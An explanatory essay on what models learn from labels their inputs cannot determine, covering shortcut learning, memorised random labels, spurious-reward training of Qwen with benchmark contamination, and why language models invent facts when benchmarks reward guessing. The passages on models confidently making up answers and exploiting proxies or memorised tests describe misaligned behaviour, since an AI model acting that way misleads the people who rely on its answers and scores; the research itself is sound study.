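# What models learn when trained on labels their inputs cannot determine

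## When an input determines a label, and what training learns when it does not

In supervised learning, a model learns to predict labels by training on examples that already have them. A spam filter learns from emails that users marked as spam, and a diagnostic model learns from scans that doctors have read. The input usually contains enough information to determine the label, but for some labels it doesn't. Suppose a customer writes to a shop, "I posted the parcel back to you on Tuesday." An honest customer and a dishonest one could both write exactly this sentence, so the text alone doesn't determine whether the customer is honest.

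This example has four distinct parts. The *input* is everything the model receives about a case, here one sentence. The *construct* is the property we want the model to judge, here honesty. The *recorded label* is the value in the dataset, such as "deceptive" in a spreadsheet column. The *hidden context* consists of the facts that the label depends on but the input does not contain, such as whether the customer went to a post office at all or just has the day wrong.

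A model trained on thousands of such messages will still learn something, and it may score well. What it learns depends on which of three gaps separates the sentence from a sound judgment of honesty. People easily confuse these gaps, even though each needs a different fix, because they can rarely tell from the test score alone which one is present.

### Three gaps between a text and its label

Even a very large input can lack the facts that determine the label. The Future of Families study followed thousands of American children born around the year 2000. Hundreds of researchers built models to predict how each child would be doing at fifteen from 12,942 survey features covering the child's first nine years. For school grades, the best model reached an R² of 0.19 on new children, where 0 means guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock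 and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. One boy, whom they call Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. That term he had attended his online school from the basement, where he often played video games. When his mother found out, she ordered him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

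The basement came after the last survey, so no algorithm could have found it in the answers. Lundberg and colleagues also describe facts that a survey could have recorded but didn't, and others that it recorded only in coarse categories. The parcel message contains much less information than their data, and it lacks a post-office receipt, which would help a great deal.

A different problem arises when the recorded label measures something other than the construct it stands for. The shop cannot know what a customer intends, so suppose its staff mark a message as deceptive whenever no parcel turns up within fourteen days. The postal service loses some parcels, so some honest messages would be marked deceptive. Even with receipts and tracking numbers in the input, a model trained on those labels would learn to predict whether parcels arrive. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019)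 describes the same substitution in COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool from the US justice system. Its documentation defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years," but arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that more data only makes a model better at capturing the flawed target.

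People often settle on such substitutes because the data are already available. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they weigh a target's validity against four other criteria, including predictability. When a candidate target fails on predictability, they may swap it for another. This is reasonable, since nobody wants a model that cannot predict its target, but it favours recorded labels that the input happens to determine, whether or not they closely match the construct.

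The remaining gap comes from the way cases reach the dataset. A *proxy* is a feature of the input that predicts the recorded label without being the construct, and a *collection artifact* is a proxy that arises from how someone gathered or processed the cases. Face classifiers for criminality, the subject of a later section, are the notorious example of learning such artifacts. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines an artifact as a feature that correlates with the label in the distribution that produced the training data, but not in an ideal distribution that represents the task people care about.

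One test of this used film reviews from IMDB, where the task is to infer from the prose whether the reviewer liked the film. Some reviewers include a score such as 6/10 in the text. In a test set of 100 reviews with scores, deleting the score changed the classifier's prediction for 9% of them. Replacing it with a score from the wrong end of the scale (1 for a positive review, 10 for a negative one) changed the prediction for 38%. The score is the reviewer's own opinion, and it counts as an artifact only because the people who set the task wanted a model that relies on the prose. Whether something is a proxy therefore depends partly on what the task is meant to measure.

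### Undetermined, noisy and difficult labels

An *undetermined label* is one whose correct value can differ between two cases with the same input. In the parcel example, two customers send the same message but one of them is lying, so the correct labels differ. Labels can also be unreliable or hard to predict for reasons other than missing facts, and those problems need different remedies.

A label is noisy when the input determines the correct value but someone recorded the wrong one. Jacobs and Wallach use a person's height as an example. Each ruler reading is a little off, but if the errors lean neither way, the average of many readings converges on the true height. Averaging does not correct self-reported heights on dating websites, because men and women both err in the same direction by exaggerating, men more often and by more. The parcel message is more like the self-reported heights.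 Labels from ten more people who read only the sentence will converge on their shared hunch about how often customers lie.

Random labeling errors also do damage, though less. If a clerk flips one label in ten at random, a message that is certainly honest has a 90% chance of being labeled "honest", and a model trained on those labels will learn to output 0.9 for it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites a more general result from Gruber and colleagues that training on error-prone labels biases a model systematically even when the individual errors are not systematic. A second, more careful clerk can correct these errors, but not the parcel label, which no clerk can determine from the sentence alone.

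A label can also be difficult to work out even though the input determines it. The digits of a 300-digit number determine whether it is prime, but no person can tell by looking.

Human disagreement is a poor guide to whether a label is undetermined or merely difficult. The widely used CIFAR-10 dataset consists of photographs that its makers found by searching for the class names and then shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. A companion dataset, CIFAR-10H, adds between 47 and 63 human judgments for each shrunken test image. People disagree about many of these images, which is unsurprising, since the originals had far more detail. On a two-class version of the data, the share of dissenting votes overestimates the error that no model can avoid. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show this in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, where a Vision Transformer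 (a standard type of image model) makes errors on only 0.05% of the test images, which is below that estimate. The shrunken images still contained enough information for a model to find labels that people were unsure about.

The unavoidable error on a task cannot be higher than the error rate a model achieves on it. A high error rate proves little about the unavoidable error, because a better model might do better. Lundberg and colleagues split prediction error into *irreducible error*, which arises when people with identical inputs have different outcomes, and *learning error*, which arises when a model fails to find the best prediction for each input. Their grade models had 2,121 training cases, so some of the poor R² may well be learning error. The interviews show that hidden context mattered for particular children, but they don't measure how much of the error it accounts for.

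The word "irreducible" is also misleading because uncertainty may be irreducible only for a given set of features. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object that such statements are "entirely conditional on information sets". An outcome that is unpredictable from one set of features may be easy to predict from a larger set. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on the calibration of uncertainty estimates, similarly notes that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that more cases of the same kind would not. For the parcel message, the tracking record would be such a feature.

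Yan and Rahal go further and argue that nobody can know whether a prediction task has reached its ceiling. This seems right for open-ended matters like the course of a life. But we can show that a label is undetermined without knowing the ceiling. One pair of cases with the same input and different correct labels is enough, such as two customers with identical records whose outcomes differ because of a lost temper at the returns desk.

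### What training aims at

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average *loss*, where loss measures how far an output is from the recorded label. Let X be the input, and let the label Y be 1 for an honest message and 0 for a deceptive one. Among all the cases that share an input x, let η (eta) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) be the fraction that are honest. The model cannot tell these cases apart, so it must return the same output p for all of them. Which p gives the smallest average loss over these cases?

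With squared loss, the penalty is (Y − p)². A fraction η of the cases incur (1 − p)² and the rest incur p², so the average is

η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = η(1 − η) + (p − η)².

Both sides of the equality expand to η − 2ηp + p². The first term on the right-hand side does not contain p, so the choice of output cannot change it. The second term is a square, which is zero when p = η and positive otherwise. The best output is therefore η, the average label among cases with that input, or E[Y | X = x]. The argument works for any numerical target. In the grades study, the best prediction for a child such as Charles is the average grade of all children with the same survey answers, including that child.

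Most deep networks train on a different loss, cross-entropy, which charges −log p when the message is honest and −log(1 − p) when it is deceptive. The average charge again splits in two:

−η log p − (1 − η) log(1 − p) = h(η) + KL(η ‖ p).

Here h(η) = −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η) is the *entropy* of the label, which measures how uncertain the label is. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two probability distributions. As before, the model cannot change the entropy term, and the KL term is zero only when p = η. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) proves the result for both losses and for more than two classes.

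Their proof also shows when a real network would return η. The network must be flexible enough to represent the right function, training must find the true minimum, and the average must run over the whole population of cases, not a finite sample. Real training meets these conditions only roughly, so η is the target that training moves towards, and a model can miss it, in particular by memorising individual cases. But a better optimiser or a bigger network only brings the output closer to η, because nothing in either formula moves the output towards the truth about a single customer.

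So much for probabilities. If the model has to commit to one label per input, the best it can do is pick the more common one, and it will then be wrong about the minority. For a single input the error rate is the smaller of η and 1 − η. Averaging over all inputs gives

irreducible error = E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X))],

which statisticians call the *Bayes error*. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* works through a homely example, predicting the sex of abalone (a sea snail) from the number of rings on the shell. Count the males and females in the whole population at each number of rings, and choose the majority. The resulting rule is "male" up to eight rings and "female" from nine. It makes many mistakes, because at most ring counts the two sexes are nearly as common as each other. Yet it is the best rule possible, and the textbook assumes a count of the entire population, so there is no more data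 to collect.

The corresponding quantity for cross-entropy is the *conditional entropy*, H(Y | X), which is the average of h(η(X)) over all inputs, measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. An input that determines its label contributes 0 bits, and an input whose label is a fair coin toss contributes 1. Irreducible error and conditional entropy are both zero if and only if every input has only one possible label.

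### One hundred identical messages

Now suppose 100 customers send the shop the same sentence about Tuesday, and 70 are honest and 30 deceptive. Assume the recorded labels are perfect, as if each customer had later confessed or produced a receipt. The labels then contain no noise and match the construct exactly, and the input lacks only the hidden context.

Every message is the same input, so η = 0.7 and the best output is 0.7. The table gives the average loss for a few alternatives.

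| Output for every message | Squared loss | Cross-entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite |

Accuracy cannot exceed 70%, which the model reaches by answering "honest" every time. Answering "honest" at random 70% of the time, to match the share of honest customers, gives an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Someone who knows that 30% of these customers lie has 0.88 bits of uncertainty both before and after reading the message, so the message gives no information about whether the customer is lying.

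The model's output correctly gives the fraction of people sending this message who are honest. It is also perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that among cases with an output of 0.7, 70% turn out honest. Ushio and colleagues use this kind of predictor, a constant equal to the overall rate, to show how little calibration guarantees. But someone at the shop who sees "0.7" beside a customer's name may wrongly read it as a finding about that customer. If 90% of next month's customers are honest, the best output for the same message becomes 0.9.

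### When the deceptive messages share a format

In a variant of this example, the shop needs more examples of deception, so it takes all 30 deceptive messages from the complaints form of a single website, which prints a row of asterisks above each message. The 70 honest ones come from ordinary email. The customers, the sentence and the labels are the same as before, but the input now includes the asterisks.

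The honest fraction is 0 among inputs with asterisks and 1 among inputs without them. Both losses fall to zero, accuracy rises from 70% to 100%, and the conditional entropy drops from 0.88 bits to 0. By every measure from the previous pages, the input now fully determines the label, but the model has learned to detect asterisks and contains no more information about honesty than before.

The training distribution differs from the intended task in the way the definition from Pezeshkpour and colleagues describes. No two cases in the shop's dataset share an input but have different labels, although some cases among its customers do, since honest people also use complaints forms. Irreducible error is a property of a distribution, so an error rate of zero on the shop's dataset does not change the irreducible error for its customers.

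Suppose the shop runs the model on all its mail, 30% of which comes through the website, and 70% of customers are honest whichever route they use. Out of every 100 messages, the model labels the 30 from the website deceptive, but 21 of those are honest. It labels the 70 emails honest, but 21 of those are deceptive, so it makes 42 errors in total. A model that ignored the input and called everybody honest would make 30. If the shop's model is completely certain of its answers, its squared loss is twice that of a constant output of 0.7, and its cross-entropy is infinite.

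Reliance on proxies of this kind is usually called *shortcut learning*, after *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classifying by the object's shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position. The network learned to classify by position, and it did no better than random guessing on pictures where position no longer matched the object.

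Training ends there because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes a model in response to differences between its outputs and the labels. Once the model has eliminated those differences by using the asterisks, no error remains from which it could learn anything subtler. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

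In the pictures of stars and moons, the shape is in the input, so a different network or a better dataset could have led to the intended rule. The parcel messages have no such rule to find, because no function of the sentence separates the honest customers from the liars. Anything that lifts accuracy above 70% has to come from somewhere other than the sentence, so a score above that ceiling should worry people. The model may be using a proxy or, as Ushio and colleagues point out, may have trained on the test cases. Sometimes the ceiling was wrong and the label was in the input after all.

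### Why a held-out test set does not help

The standard safeguard in machine learning is to set aside a random part of the data before training and test the model on it afterwards. This works well against *overfitting*, where a model fits peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur in new ones, but it does not work against the asterisks.

Suppose the shop has 1,000 messages in the same proportions and holds out 200 at random. About 60 of those are deceptive, and all of them have asterisks, because a random split preserves the pattern in both sets. An oracle that knows what every customer did on Tuesday would label all 200 messages exactly as the asterisk detector does. The two would therefore get the same accuracy, the same loss and the same value on any other metric that compares outputs with recorded labels. Since the test results would be the same whether or not the model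 could judge honesty, they are not evidence that it can.

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fit the training data. Some of those also fit a test set from the same source, which excludes overfitted rules. Shortcuts pass that test but fail on data that differ systematically from the training data. Most benchmarks include only the same-source test.

Choosing between models by held-out score can even select the worse one. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) describes models that learn to drive a car or control a robot by imitating recordings of an expert. Experts act smoothly, so the action at one moment is nearly always the same as the action just before. A model that relies on this regularity gets a lower loss on both the training and validation recordings, but fails catastrophically when it drives an actual car.

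If the shop only ever applies the model to messages from the same two sources, collected in the same way, the asterisk rule will keep being right, and the shop may not care why. That fully justifies the model for a narrow enough use, but not once someone calls the product a deception detector or an honest customer fills in the form. The held-out score is good evidence that the model predicts this recorded label in data from this source, but it isn't evidence of *construct validity*, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure.

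A larger test set does not help either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves a closely related fact. In its example, a hidden coin has already landed heads or tails, and observations come from two places. At the first, labels are fresh coin tosses unconnected with the hidden coin; at the second, the label is the hidden coin's result. Even a million observations from the first place carry no information about the hidden coin, while one from the second reveals it. For the shop, the second place is the combinations that its collection left out: honest messages with asterisks and deceptive emails. A handful of these would expose the rule, whereas ten million more messages from the old sources would only confirm it.

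Young also works out what happens when informative cases are rare rather than absent, which is closer to how real datasets look. A model learns essentially nothing from n cases unless at least about 1 in n is informative. Suppose one in 10,000 messages from the shop's sources is honest and has asterisks. A test set of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of containing none. If it contains one, the model gets it wrong, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 99.9%.

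## Memorised labels and invented facts: what happens when nothing in the input predicts the target

The shop's model learned a rule based on the asterisks, and it kept working on new messages from the same sources. Suppose the shop deletes the asterisks and prints a random order number above each message. The numbers are unrelated to honesty, so no rule predicts the label from the input. But each input is now unique, and a large enough network can bring its training loss to zero by memorising which number goes with which label.

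This is consistent with the result that the best output for an input is the average of its labels. When each input occurs once in the training set, that average is its one recorded label, 0 or 1. A network outputs 0.7 only if it treats the messages as alike, and a network that stores them separately gets a lower training loss.

The network's accuracy on new messages depends on how it interpolates between the messages it has memorised. If it copies the label of the memorised message with the nearest number, it is right 58% of the time, no better than if it answered "honest" at random 70% of the time. Always answering "honest" would be right 70% of the time. A held-out test reveals this failure, although it could not detect the asterisk rule.

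### Fitting random labels

Real networks memorise in this way under ordinary training settings. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), researchers replaced the label of every training photograph with a random one and trained standard image classifiers without changing the settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly. On CIFAR-10, they also fitted the labels perfectly whatever proportion was randomised. Each photograph kept the same random label throughout training, so after enough passes through the data a network could recognise the photograph and return its label.

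With ten classes, a network trained on purely random labels should score about 10% on new photographs, no better than chance. A perfect training score therefore cannot show whether the labels were related to the images.

Such a network still learns something about the images. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained networks on randomly labelled photographs and then retrained them on different data. These networks learned the new task faster than networks that started from scratch. During the first round of training, their weights had aligned with the main directions in which the images vary, which do not depend on the labels. The later layers specialise in the arbitrary labels, which can hide the benefit.

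Memorisation can be fairly harmless. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined language models that had memorised noisy labels in reasoning tasks. The models still used the mechanisms they had learned from the clean cases, and in one task memorisation only slightly shifted the activity of existing neurons. Memorisation becomes harmful when there is also a proxy to learn, as Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) show in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. In the earlier asterisk example, if a few honest customers did use the complaints form, their messages would be the only evidence against the asterisk rule. A network with room to memorise could store those messages one by one as exceptions. Its training loss would then be zero, so further training would not move it away from the rule. Bayat and colleagues propose using predictions on held-out cases to detect memorisation, and adjusting the model's outputs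 during training accordingly.

### Rewarding a language model at random

A stranger version of the random-label experiment used language models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several answers to a maths problem, and a program checks each one and rewards the correct ones. Training then makes the rewarded answers more probable and the others less so. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) kept this procedure but replaced the checker with progressively worse substitutes, including a coin toss. They mainly tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, which scored 49.4% on the 500-problem benchmark MATH-500 before this training.

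| Which answers earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct ones | 29.1 |
| Those matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Any with a final answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss gives no information about which ones are correct, yet it produced nearly three quarters of the gain from a real checker. Rewarding a random 70%, 30% or 0.1% of answers also raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo2 models, which come from other developers, mostly failed to improve or got worse with the spurious rewards, and OLMo2 improved markedly only when the reward went to correct answers.

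Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to habits from pretraining. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for answers in ordinary prose. After training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to as much as 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems where the model switched from prose to code. To test the explanation directly, the researchers made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points and lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6.

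Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening of habits by random rewards to *clipping*, a limit on how far one round of training can move the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word). Without clipping, random pushes up and down should cancel, because the training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average of its group. With a typical limit of 20%, a token whose probability has risen by more than that gets no further push from rewards, while penalties still pull it down. A token that starts at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit this limit, which is impossible, so it never gets this extra downward pull. But if its probability falls by more than 20%, penalties stop pushing it down while rewards can still raise it. Over many updates, likely tokens should therefore become even more likely. When the researchers removed clipping, the gains no longer appeared reliably,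 and individual runs went up or down by chance.

### Memorised benchmarks and other explanations

Qwen's training data might also have included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, often when the text it was given didn't include the actual question. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures dropped to 0% and 2%.

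Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen, while random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain. This is good evidence that the 21.4-point gain depends heavily on MATH-500 in particular. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the "correct" reward in these runs gave partial credit for answers close to the right number.

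The prompt partly explains why Qwen started at only 49.4% if it had memorised so many answers. Wu and colleagues found that the base model does much better without the standard chat formatting, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brings it back to that level. Shao and colleagues' follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes an irrelevant prompt that raises the score by 19.4 points with no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that a reinforcement learning result should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

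Some evidence also comes from inside the network. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that training with wrong rewards made Qwen more certain of MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama did not show this pattern. They traced the retrieval of answers to a few middle layers, and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling particular neurons. However, they treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion. On LiveMathBench they saw a small gain on the same questions whichever reward they used, which they suggest came from the model learning to lay out its solutions better.

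Memorised test questions may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also got gains with a stronger Llama model, and argue that misplaced rewards do less harm to a model that is already mostly right. They also dispute that clipping explains the gains, because it affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their Qwen runs and switching it off often helped. But the Llama model was trained from a base model and a teacher model that both show signs of having seen MATH-500, so its gains are weak evidence against contamination.

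*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by using synthetic arithmetic and versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its pretraining. Random rewards raised one late version's accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points across eight runs. Most of that gain came from four runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The 26.8-point average was the largest gain among twelve late versions. Only three gained more than 10 points on average, and the largest average loss was 11.8 points.

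In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When the instruction to solve a maths problem stayed in the prompt, some runs' scores on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. So the prompt can elicit a skill the model already has, and random updates sometimes make that skill more reliable. However, picking out the best runs requires the answer key, which the training was supposed to do without.

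*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, leaves the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping. Memorised problems and a badly chosen prompt seem enough to explain most of Qwen's headline gain, but they don't explain the OLMo-2 runs. Under every explanation, the improvement came from the model's pretraining, since the coin flips carried no information.

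### Targets that contain facts the model lacks

Language models are trained to produce target text that often includes facts missing from the prompt. For example, a training sentence might give an obscure person's birthday. The label is technically determined, because the name picks out one correct date. But no pattern links names to birthdays, so a model that has never seen this person's birthday has little basis for predicting it.

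A classifier that cannot determine the label from its input can output a probability such as 0.7. A text generator represents the same kind of uncertainty by spreading probability over many possible continuations, such as about 0.27% for each of 365 possible birthdays. That distribution may be exactly right, but the model samples one date, and the reader, who never sees the probabilities, gets a sentence that looks as definite as one about Einstein's birthday. "I don't know" would be a better answer, but the model writes it only as often as people did in similar places in the training text, which is rarely.

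Some summarisation datasets take the opening sentence of a news article as the summary and the rest as the input. If only the opening sentence gives a crash victim's age, the model cannot learn to find the age in the input, but it can still learn that summaries of crash reports usually state one. Held-out summaries from the same newspaper usually state an age too, so a model that invents one may get a better test score than a model that leaves it out.

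Fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a pretrained model to a task, can have a similar effect with plain questions and answers. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this by varying how many of the examples contained facts the model did not already know. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those that matched its existing knowledge. As it learned them, its tendency to give false answers to other questions rose in proportion. Stopping training early would therefore avoid some of this increase.

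*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related work in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions in the same style as the answers to unfamiliar examples in their training data. If those answers were all confident, the model would learn to answer confidently whenever it doesn't know. Likewise, pairing the unfamiliar examples with "I don't know" should teach it to abstain. Another approach is to leave out the unfamiliar examples. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites evidence that fine-tuning only on questions the model can probably already answer gives better test accuracy than using all the data.

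Answers written by experts are harder to fix. A doctor who writes a training answer about a rare disease naturally includes facts that doctors know. Training on that answer teaches a model to recall those facts if it learned them in pretraining, and to make facts up if it did not. The prompt is the same in both cases, and the doctor cannot see which model will train on the answer. The prompt therefore cannot determine whether the right target is an answer or "I don't know", because that depends on what the model has already learned. Someone who writes "I don't know" when the model has learned the answer trains it to withhold that answer.

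### Why calibrated models make things up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary pretraining leads models to invent facts even if every sentence in the training data is true. When the researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The argument compares writing with an easier task, telling valid statements from errors. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Mix true training text and randomly chosen errors half and half, and use the language model as a classifier: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If this classifier is wrong at a rate err_iiv ("is it valid"), then the rate at which the model writes errors satisfies

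err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining keeps δ small because if the model gave these statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would lower the cross-entropy.

In the proof, 2 · err_iiv is the share of true text below the threshold plus the share of errors above it, because the test is half true text and half errors. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the share of errors above it is at most the probability that the model writes one of them. A calibrated model must write statements from below the threshold as often as they occur in the training text. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|,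 so the rest of the model's output below the threshold must be errors. Adding the two parts and allowing for δ gives the bound.

For an unknown birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid responses to errors, |V|/|E|, is tiny. If the model cannot tell true from false, its error rate when classifying responses as valid or invalid, err_iiv, is close to one half, and the lower bound on the rate at which it generates errors is close to 1.

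A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the facts that appear only once in a sample to estimate how many birthdays a model will not know. If 200 out of 1,000 mentions of birthdays concern people who appear nowhere else in the sample, the chance that the next mention concerns someone new is about 20%. Kalai and colleagues prove that when facts are truly arbitrary, the error rate is, with high probability, at least this *singleton rate*, minus some corrections. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million training examples, the corrections for birthdays bring the bound down to about 18%, less δ. With only ten thousand examples, the corrections exceed the singleton rate and the bound is uninformative. The singletons only indicate how many other facts the model never saw. It may have memorised the singletons themselves, so the theorem does not imply that it gets them wrong.

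An earlier version of the result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), had no prompts and no option to abstain. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one of the earlier paper's bounds becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements, unless one also assumes something about how probable those statements are.

### Tests that reward guessing

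A pretrained model could still learn later to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for the limited progress on this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so a developer who wants a high score should want the model to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

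They propose to state a confidence target t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Someone who is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9 a mistake costs nine points, and an answer that is 80% likely to be right loses a point on average. With a target of 0.5 the same answer gains 0.6. The article that followed in *Nature*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, again blames next-word prediction and accuracy scores, and notes that the problem persists despite retrieval, consistency checks and human feedback.

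Some researchers think this gets the cause wrong. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) argues that hallucination is built into the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, so better incentives cannot remove it. It relies on a proof by Xu and colleagues that no computable model can match every computable ground truth. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a list of answers and a calculator never hallucinates if it says "I don't know" to everything else. This counterexample works, and it shows that the disagreement is partly about whether an abstention counts as a failure. It also shows that avoiding errors is easy if the system doesn't have to be useful.

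A better objection is that the scoring argument shows how a model should behave to maximise its score, but not how much of the problem in real models comes from benchmarks. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists a competing source, human raters who prefer answers that agree with them, which belongs with the discussion of reward models.

### Training models to state their confidence

Models often have usable information about their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and can judge their own answers. Later training can make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning.

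One remedy is to make the model state a confidence q with each answer and to reward it for accuracy and calibration together. Let C be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let the reward be C − (C − q)². For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward works out as

p² − (p − q)².

The best q is therefore p, for the same reason that squared loss leads a classifier to predict the average label. Being right more often still increases the expected reward, because p² rises with p. In 2025, Damani and colleagues trained language models with this kind of reward and reported much better calibration with no loss of accuracy, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse.

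Such training changes how a model reports what it knows but doesn't supply missing facts. Kalai and colleagues explicitly leave out errors that depend on what they too call "hidden context", such as when someone asks about phones but means landlines. The parcel message is one of these cases. A perfectly calibrated model would give each of the 100 customers a 70% chance of being honest. With a confidence target of 0.5, it would call them all honest, and with a target of 0.9, it would decline to judge any of them.

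## How data collection creates a predictable label: faces, X-rays and program code

The asterisks in the parcel example appeared because the shop took its deceptive messages from one website and its honest ones from ordinary email. Researchers often build datasets the same way, taking positive cases from wherever someone has already gathered them, such as a police archive, and negative cases from somewhere convenient.

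If every positive case comes from source A and every negative case from source B, the recorded label and the source are the same variable. The best output for an input x is then the probability that x came from source A, and Bayes' rule gives the odds:

P(A | x) / P(B | x) = (n_A / n_B) × P(x | A) / P(x | B).

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of cases from sources A and B. The last ratio is high for any input that is more common in source A, whether because of the construct, the camera or the file format. If no input could have come from both sources, the irreducible error on that dataset is zero, even when the label depends entirely on hidden context.

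### Faces from police files and faces from the web

Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, trained classifiers to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They collected 1,856 ID photos of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 with no facial hair or scars. Of the 730 "criminal" photos, 330 were pictures of wanted suspects published by police, and a city police department supplied the other 400 in confidence. The 1,126 "non-criminal" photos came from the web and showed waiters, drivers, doctors, professors and others, about half with university degrees. The best of the four classifiers, a convolutional neural network (a standard type of image model), correctly classified 89.51% of the photos held out from its training. Labeling every photo "non-criminal" would have been correct for about 61% of them.

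To remove superficial differences, Wu and Zhang cropped each photo to the face and upper neck, shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels, converted it to greyscale and gave every photo the same distribution of brightness. They also tested adding visible random noise to mask any traces of particular cameras. The network's accuracy fell to 76.88%, and they took the remaining accuracy as evidence that it did not depend on the cameras. But facial expressions such as frowns would still be visible through that noise, so the network could have used them.

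In another check, Wu and Zhang labelled the photos at random and retrained the classifiers, whose accuracy fell to 48%. They inferred that their original result was not due to overfitting. That may be right, but random labelling removes any link between the label and where a photo came from, along with everything else that could predict the label. Accuracy would therefore have fallen whether or not the original dataset contained a collection artifact.

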